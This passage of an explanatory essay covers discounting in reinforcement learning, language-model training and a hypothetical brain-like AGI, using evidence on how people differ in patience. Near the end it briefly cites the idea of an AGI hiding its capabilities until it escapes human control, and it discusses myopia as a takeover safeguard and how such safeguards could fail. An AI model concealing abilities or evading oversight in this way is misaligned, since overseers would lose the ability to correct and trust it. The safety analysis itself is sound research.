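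In their argument, the value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations, so it is one polynomial in γ divided by another. The difference between two policies' values is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, which is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many points. Which policy is better can change only at such a point. With finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many policies and so finitely many of these points, one of which must be the last before 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the range of γ therefore divides into finitely many segments, with one policy that is best throughout each. The choice between 10 and 15 has two segments, and the example with the delayed loss has three.

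In practice, the last threshold may be too close to 1 to help much. If the 15 arrives after 10,000 steps instead of 100, the threshold rises from .996 to .99996. It can be much closer to 1 when chance affects what happens next. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, cite problems where the horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3) steps for n situations, or about a billion steps for 90 situations.

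The result also depends on the problem being finite. Suppose a reward grows by 1 for every step the agent waits, without limit, and the agent can collect it only once. If the agent collects it after n steps, its discounted value at the start is n·γ^n, which is greatest when n is about equal to the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). An agent with a γ of .99 waits about 100 steps, and one with a γ of .995 waits about 200. This problem has no last threshold, because doubling the horizon roughly doubles the wait however long the horizon already is.

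### Why patient agents can learn badly

An agent that learns from experience may not find the best policy for its γ. For such an agent, raising γ changes both what it tries to maximize and how hard the values are to learn.

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025), the difficulty of learning with a longer horizon usually outweighed the benefit. The study trained four common algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks, such as walking or pushing an object, with ten runs of 3 million steps each. Raising γ from .99 to .999 lengthened the horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. Final performance fell in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, although some of the falls were small enough to be due to chance. On one walking task with a humanoid robot, the agents' advantage over random movement shrank by 42 to 75 per cent, depending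 on the algorithm.

The researchers measured performance as average undiscounted reward per step. By that measure, more patience should have helped, or at least done little harm, if the agents had learned equally well. The main exception was a swimming task, where three of the four algorithms improved by 68 to 709 per cent. None of the algorithms had learned to swim well in most runs, so these percentages partly reflect a low starting point.

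One reason for the falls is that a high γ adds a large constant to every value. If a policy earns an average reward of r per step, the value of each situation is roughly:

V = r / (1 − γ) + (how much better or worse this situation is than average)

Only the second part, which differs between situations, helps the agent choose. Suppose r is 1 and the second part differs by 3 between two situations. With γ at .99, their values are about 100 and 103. With γ at .999, they are about 1,000 and 1,003, and a 1 per cent error in either estimate can hide the difference. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) uses the same decomposition to explain why learning can be very slow when γ is near 1.

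Two further results from the robot experiments support this explanation. Adding 100 to every reward makes the constant much larger without changing the best policy in these tasks, and it lowered performance in 59 of the 60 combinations. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward removes much of the constant, and it improved or maintained performance in almost every case. Performance still declined at high γ after this correction, but less sharply, so the constant is probably only part of the problem.

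Other recent work also finds drawbacks to a long horizon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust a search program's settings as it ran. Larger discount factors helped them plan over long runs but made learning less stable. In a small navigation task in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), however, changing γ altered the best route but hardly affected how fast the agent learned. The task may have had few enough situations for the agent to estimate the value of each one accurately, whereas the robots' neural networks had to generalize.

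### When the agent's model is poor

A lower γ can also help an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of the world, even if the programmer cares about the long run. The classic study, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), tested this on 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. In each problem, a planner estimated the effects of every action using between 5 and 50 short sequences of random behaviour. It then found the best policy for its estimated model at various values of γ, and the researchers evaluated each policy in the true problem with a γ of .99.

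Planning usually worked best with a γ below the true value of .99. As the planning γ rose from 0, the loss compared with the best possible policy first fell and then rose. With more data, the loss shrank and the best planning γ moved closer to .99.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, where a method learns chance patterns in its data. If γ is zero, only immediate rewards matter, so mistakes about which situation an action leads to don't change the planner's choices. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some model of where actions lead. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies could be best, the more likely it is that a bad one looks best by chance.

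They also prove an upper limit on the loss, which has two parts. One comes from planning with too short a horizon, and it disappears when the planning γ equals the true one. The other comes from errors in the model and grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)², which is also the slope of the horizon. Raising γ from .9 to .99 therefore multiplies this second part by at least 100. Because it shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, keeping it constant would take at least 10,000 times as much. This is the worst case, and the loss in a typical problem can be much smaller.

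*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) later extended this idea to agents that learn values without a model. It showed that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularizer, a penalty that discourages a learner from fitting its data too closely. The benefit depended on the amount and kind of data.

Poor information about the present can favour a shorter horizon too. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with γ set to one of five values from 0 to .98. With accurate sensors, the highest γ earned the most reward. With moderate sensor noise, some agents with a lower γ did better, and with heavy noise none of them learned the task. They also generated 10,000 random problems and made some situations look identical to the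 agent. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the agent could tell fewer situations apart, and planning ahead had no benefit when every situation looked the same.

However, noise does not always favour a low γ. In *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a higher γ worked better when noise was high, and a lower γ worked better when noise was low. The noise was random variation added to the agent's actions to make it explore. A long horizon may average out the effects of such variation, but it can't provide information that the agent's sensors miss.

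These experiments can separate the γ an agent plans with from the γ that describes what its programmer wants, which a choice test on people cannot do. The two can differ, and planning over a short horizon may serve a long-term goal better than planning over a long one. As data accumulate, the best planning γ should rise. *Q(γ_H)* (2026) applies this idea to an agent that uses many discount factors and gives more weight to the longer horizons as its confidence grows.

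### Discounting in language models

Nearly all programs that train language models by reinforcement learning set the discount parameter γ to 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). A model's answer has a limited length, so the return stays finite without discounting. Often the only reward comes at the end, for a correct answer. In that case, a γ below 1 makes a correct answer worth less the longer it is.

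Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to shorten models' reasoning. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the reasoning. Suppose one way of answering is right 90 per cent of the time and takes 400 tokens, and another is right 80 per cent and takes 200. The longer one has the higher return only if γ is above about .9994. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, among a finite set of policies, if γ is close enough to 1, the policies with the highest return are the most accurate ones and, among those, the ones with the shortest reasoning.

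In their experiments, Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved 91 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with or without discounting, but discounting shortened its average answer from 218 tokens to 170. On four harder sets, another model, Phi-4, gave answers 33 to 43 per cent shorter with discounting. Its accuracy rose on three sets and fell by about one percentage point on the fourth. The researchers had chosen each γ so that accuracy in training did not fall. When they lowered γ further in a smaller model, its answers became even shorter, but its accuracy could fall.

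Results conflict for language models that act over many turns, for example by using software. With a γ of .95 per turn, an action 40 turns before the final reward gets only 13 per cent of the credit it would get without discounting. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that raising γ from .95 to 1 increased the share of tasks completed by about 3 percentage points in a model with 4 billion parameters, 10 points with 9 billion and 13 points with 35 billion. Discounting had made the models take fewer turns, and it lowered their performance most on the harder tasks, which need more steps.

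*GAGPO* (2026) found the opposite with a 1.5-billion-parameter model doing simulated household tasks in text. A γ of .95 gave the best results, and raising it to 1 made them substantially worse. *GAGPO* attributes this to noise in the estimates of how much each action contributed. The difference in model size fits the pattern in *ProCredit*, where the smallest model gained least from a γ of 1. But the tasks and training methods also differed, and any of these three differences could have reversed the effect.

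## What human variation implies for a brain-like AGI

Nobody can yet build a brain-like AGI and vary its settings, so the closest substitute is to compare people. They share one basic brain design, but in the foraging study k differed 60-fold between people one standard deviation above the middle and people one standard deviation below it. This suggests that a brain-like AGI with slightly wrong settings might be far more or far less patient than its designers intended.

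Byrnes and others have published related ideas, but the conclusions here about a machine's patience are new inferences from evidence on how people differ in delay discounting. The calculations that test them are also new, except those credited to a named author.

### Innate drives and a setting for patience

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that people are born with different reward functions, so the same experience can be more rewarding to one brain than to another. He considers these heritable differences a major reason why adult personality is heritable. When a reader suggested online that much of the variation in personality comes from the weights that the steering subsystem gives to different drives, Byrnes strongly agreed but added that the link between innate settings and visible traits is complicated. For example, two people may both be extraverted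 for different reasons.

This idea is about how much people want different things, not how much they discount them for delay. Byrnes has also written that the brain probably has an adjustable parameter related to time discounting, though he doubts that it works like γ in ordinary reinforcement learning. In his account, the brain judges how appealing the current thought is, rather than adding up discounted future rewards, and that thought may include a plan and its expected results. The thought "I'll go to the gym so that I get fit" can be appealing today because it includes getting fit, even though the exercise is unpleasant and the benefit is months away.

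If Byrnes is right, a designer could copy the brain's discount parameter exactly and still produce an impatient machine by leaving out other drives. Asterisk gives the example of play and exploration, which bring an animal immediate rewards but also teach it skills that become useful only later. A young animal can therefore act in its long-term interest without valuing the future.

### How much do the settings differ?

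Studies of discounting measure how much k varies between people. They do not measure how much the brain settings behind it vary, and a designer needs to know both. Suppose that a single setting, x, controlled k, and that the relationship were a straight line on logarithmic scales. Then:

change in ln k = (SD of ln k / SD of ln x) × change in ln x

Only part of the spread in k belongs in this formula, because some of it comes from measurement error and people's circumstances. The share associated with genetic differences is a rough guide to how much to include. If that share is 38 per cent, the average from twin studies, the genetic part of ln k has a standard deviation of about 1.26. Two people who differed only in this part, one a standard deviation above the mean and the other a standard deviation below it, would differ about 12-fold in k. If the share is instead the 10 per cent that genome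 scans attribute to common variants, they would differ less than fourfold.

The table uses the twin figure to show how k would change if a designer made the setting 10 per cent too high, assuming that a higher setting raises k.

| One standard deviation of the setting among people | k multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 12 |
| 20 per cent | 1.9 |
| 50 per cent | 1.3 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |

The spread in k is the same in every row, so a wide spread among people is compatible with a machine whose patience is extremely sensitive to its settings or hardly sensitive at all.

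Thousands of genetic variants contribute to discounting, each with a tiny effect. This suggests that k is not very sensitive to an error in any one setting, but it could still be very sensitive to an error that affects many settings at once. Suppose that ln k depends on 1,000 independent settings that contribute equally. Getting one of them wrong by the amount it typically varies between people would change k by only 4 per cent. If all 1,000 were wrong by a tenth of that amount, in random directions, k would typically be off by about 13 per cent. But if all the errors pushed k in the same direction, as they could if one mistaken assumption affected every setting, k would be off by a factor of more than 50.

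Thousands of variants could also all alter the same signal in the brain, in which case k could depend strongly on that signal even though each variant has little effect on k.

### Evidence from large changes to the brain

Drugs provide a more direct test because they change a known signal. In the largest trial of haloperidol, a dose that blocks most D2 dopamine receptors in the striatum nearly halved k. If blocking most of the receptors at least halves the signal, k changed by no more than the signal did, in proportion. A 10 per cent error in that signal would then change k by 10 per cent or less, as in the last row of the table. This is weak evidence about brain settings in general, because the brain may partly compensate for a blocked receptor and trials of dopamine drugs have found effects in opposite directions.

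Addiction also shifts patience by less than healthy people differ from one another. Patients differ from controls by about 0.6 of a standard deviation on average. Even if addiction caused that whole gap, most patients would still be within the ordinary range.

Patience could be much more sensitive to the strength of a drive when another drive opposes it. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) models a person who discounts a future loss but also dreads it while waiting. At short delays, the effective discount rate is the ordinary rate minus the rate at which dread builds up. If the ordinary rate is 5 per cent a day and dread adds 4.5 per cent of the loss a day, the effective rate is 0.5 per cent a day. Making dread 10 per cent stronger cuts the effective rate tenfold, to 0.05 per cent. Making it 20 per cent stronger turns the effective rate negative, so the person would rather take the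 loss at once. A brain-like AGI with many competing drives could have several pairs that nearly cancel in this way.

The planning horizon rises steeply as γ approaches 1, which is a separate reason to expect high sensitivity. A small absolute error in γ changes the horizon a great deal, while a small percentage error in the discount rate changes it much less. Which error is more likely depends on how the machine stores the parameter, and human variation provides no evidence about that.

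### From a discount rate to behaviour

A large difference in k need not produce a large difference in behaviour. Among the teenagers in IMAGEN, an almost twentyfold difference in k was associated with a difference of only about eight percentage points in the chance of starting to smoke. Learning agents can also be insensitive to their discount factor, γ. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) trained agents with different discount factors to play video games. Cutting γ from .99 to .9 shortened the horizon from 100 steps to 10, but raised the score by only 15 per cent in one game and 18 per cent in another. But the agents did poorly when γ was .9999.

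*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a small navigation task in which the best policy stopped changing once the discount factor γ passed about .83, a horizon of six steps. The paper also warns that the performance of learning methods often depends heavily on γ, and that the critical value is a problem for designers.

How much a change in the discount rate affects behaviour also depends on how the rewards grow. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an agent should wait as long as a reward is growing faster than the discount rate. If the reward grows by a fixed amount each day, as in an earlier example, raising the discount rate from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent a day shortens a wait of about 20 days by less than a day. But if the reward grows by 5 per cent a day, the same increase makes the agent collect it immediately instead of waiting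 forever.

Planning may also compensate for a steep basic discount rate. A reward lost half its value in about a second for the average dopamine neuron in Masset and colleagues' mice, and in 192 days for the typical adult in the foraging study. This compares different species, but the gap fits Byrnes's idea that a brain can pursue distant goals by finding the thought of them appealing now. The direct evidence that planning makes people patient is weaker, since Solway and colleagues found no link between planning and discounting.

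It would be risky to assume that an AGI's behaviour will depend on its discount rate as weakly as a teenager's smoking does. Parents, laws, friends and lack of money all influence whether a teenager smokes, whatever their discount rate. An AGI might face fewer such influences and make far more choices in which patience matters.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Some causes of human impatience would not carry over to a machine. Tannira and Bettencourt regard the risk of never collecting a reward as the most important source of discounting. The person might die first, for example, or the reward might spoil. They also show that slower growth in a reward has the same effect on choices as a higher discount rate. If much of the variation between people reflects such risks and opportunities, it is weak evidence of what changing the brain's settings would do. A machine with secure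 backups would face different risks, and could be more patient than people even with identical settings.

Other differences could make machines vary more. Evolution has removed many settings that prevent a brain from working, and studies of discounting include only people who can understand the task, but neither filter limits the settings a designer can try. In *Heritability*, Byrnes warns that a roughly linear relationship between genes and a trait may fail beyond the normal human range, or even at its edges. He notes that a learning rate, which controls how much a program changes with each new experience, works badly if it is too high or too low. A setting that has a modest effect on patience among living people may therefore have a larger one outside their range.

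A machine could also fall outside the human range by running at a different speed from a brain. All human brains run at much the same speed, so we can't learn the effect of changing speed from differences between people. Suppose a machine runs 100 times as fast as a brain and discounts per step of its own processing. If its settings otherwise match those of a person with a half-value delay of 192 days, its half-value delay will be less than two days.

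Developers can also copy a machine exactly. The typical k of 1,000 people drawn at random will nearly always be within about 14 per cent of the population's, but 1,000 copies of one machine all start with the same k. If the design process scattered settings as widely as people's rates vary, that k would have about a one in three chance of being too high or too low by a factor of nearly eight or more. But developers can test one copy thousands of times and correct any error before making the rest.

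The copies may diverge if they keep learning. Among the nine-year-olds described earlier, identical twins' discounting scores correlated at only .27, or about .4 after correcting for the scores' reliability of .67. A developer can also copy a machine after it has learned, memories included, and those copies would start out more alike than any twins.

### How training could change the effect of a setting

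Training could correct an error in a setting or magnify it. If developers reward an agent for finishing long tasks, it may learn habits and plans that make it act patiently despite a steep discount rate. But in Kinley's simulations, an agent learned the value of a delayed reward only by waiting for it, so an agent that starts out slightly impatient may wait too rarely to learn that waiting is worthwhile.

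The discount factor also affects what an agent learns to notice. In one of the video games, agents with a γ of .99 paid attention to two groups of objects, while agents with a γ of .9 could focus on an immediate threat. Resetting γ after training would not immediately undo such a difference.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to respond faster than such agents when someone changes its innate drives. Nausea, for example, can make a person reluctant to order a cake for next week, even though they know they will want it by then. Changing the weights of a brain-like AGI's drives could alter its long-term plans just as quickly, before it had learned anything new.

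### An agent that changes its own preferences

An AGI might also alter how it discounts. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an agent that discounts hyperbolically, with a k of 1 per day, and can foresee its own preference reversals. On Monday it prefers $30 on Wednesday to $16 on Tuesday, but it knows that on Tuesday it will take the $16.

Miller and Yampolskiy show that it could prevent this by rewriting its preferences to permanently keep the weight it gave each future date when it made the change. A reward t days away would then have a weight of 1/(1 + t + m) instead of 1/(1 + t), where m is the number of days since the change.

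This change would make the agent steadily more patient. For any starting k, comparing a later reward with an immediate one after m days gives:

(1 + km) / (1 + k(t + m)) = 1 / (1 + k't), where k' = k / (1 + km)

The half-value delay, 1/k', is therefore 1/k + m, so it grows by one day every day. Suppose two AGIs start with half-value delays of 25 days and 4.1 years, the 60-fold difference from the foraging study. Ten years after both make the change, their half-value delays will be 10.1 and 14.1 years, and their discount rates will differ by a factor of only 1.4. Their starting rates would still determine how they weigh rewards soon after the change, but would affect later choices less and less.

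*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested related discount rules in a simulated general-purpose agent. Hyperbolic discounting could make the agent procrastinate. The agent's age affected when it chose to collect distant rewards under a rule that lengthened its horizon over time.

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not rewrite its preferences, at least at first:

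- Its creators may have made this impossible.
- It may not want to, because the change would conflict with other goals.
- It may be able to bind its future self in other ways, such as by limiting that self's intelligence or information.
- It may wait until it is no longer under human control, to avoid revealing what it can do.
- The change may take time that it would rather spend gathering resources.
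- Time passes at different rates for observers moving at very different speeds, so it may lack a single clock on which to base the new preferences.

They advise programmers to choose preferences that are consistent over time from the start.

### Proposals to limit an AGI's horizon

Some people have proposed making an AGI impatient on purpose so that it is safer to test. One online proposal is to give it a very short half-life of value, which is the delay that halves a reward's value. Its author estimates that taking over the world would multiply a paperclip-making AGI's payoff by about 10³⁰, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰, so a takeover that needed more than about 100 half-lives would not be worthwhile. With a half-life of one second, that limit is about 100 seconds.

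The calculation assumes exponential discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting with a half-value delay of one second, a reward 10³⁰ times as large is worth waiting up to about 10³⁰ seconds for, far longer than the age of the universe. The shape of the curve therefore matters much more here than any plausible error in k. Ordinary discounting tests would be a poor way to check the shape, because the delayed reward is only a few times larger than the immediate one, and the two curves differ much less over that range.

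Others in these discussions object that an AGI could gain power through a series of steps that each pay off immediately, or that a very capable one could do great damage within hours. The second objection implies that whether a discount rate is short-sighted depends on how fast the agent can act.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes how an agent that gives no weight to later rewards could still act as if it did. Suppose pressing a button earns the agent 1 point now but makes each agent after step 1,000 lose a total of 10 points. An agent that knows it is at an early step will press the button. It will not press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000, because its own expected loss then exceeds 1 point. The essay also warns that an agent trained only on immediate rewards may still think about the future.

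### Testing machines with human tasks

Researchers have already given human discounting tests to language models, which are not brain-like in Byrnes's sense. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports MCQ discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human controls. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. The researchers could shift the smaller model's preferences either way by adding a signal to its internal activity, and the strongest setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by 3.4.

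The low rates may not reflect a stable preference. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues set a deadline of one to five years, about half the time the smaller model still chose money that would arrive in ten years. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not change with delay and the size of the later reward in the orderly way that discounting predicts. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that some reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future, so a model's measured patience can depend on how the prompt is worded.

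A better test of sensitivity would use small agents with the main parts of Byrnes's design: a learned model of the world, several innate drives and a system that evaluates plans. Researchers could change one setting at a time by 10 or 50 per cent, retrain the agents and find their indifference points at several delays. They could then change many settings together, both in random directions and all in the direction that raises k. Testing the agents throughout training would show whether learning shrinks or magnifies the differences.

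The tasks should include waits that the agents actually experience, as in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), which adapts the marshmallow test for language-model agents. Adding a pause after the smaller reward would distinguish discounting from dislike of waiting, and guaranteeing the later reward would distinguish discounting from doubt that it will arrive.

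Such experiments would need many agents, because agents with identical settings can learn differently by chance. If ln k had a standard deviation of 0.5 among agents with the same setting, about ten agents at each setting would give a good chance of detecting a doubling of k. Detecting a 10 per cent change would take more than 400 at each setting. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiments with larger agents, because better planning might make the discount setting matter less.
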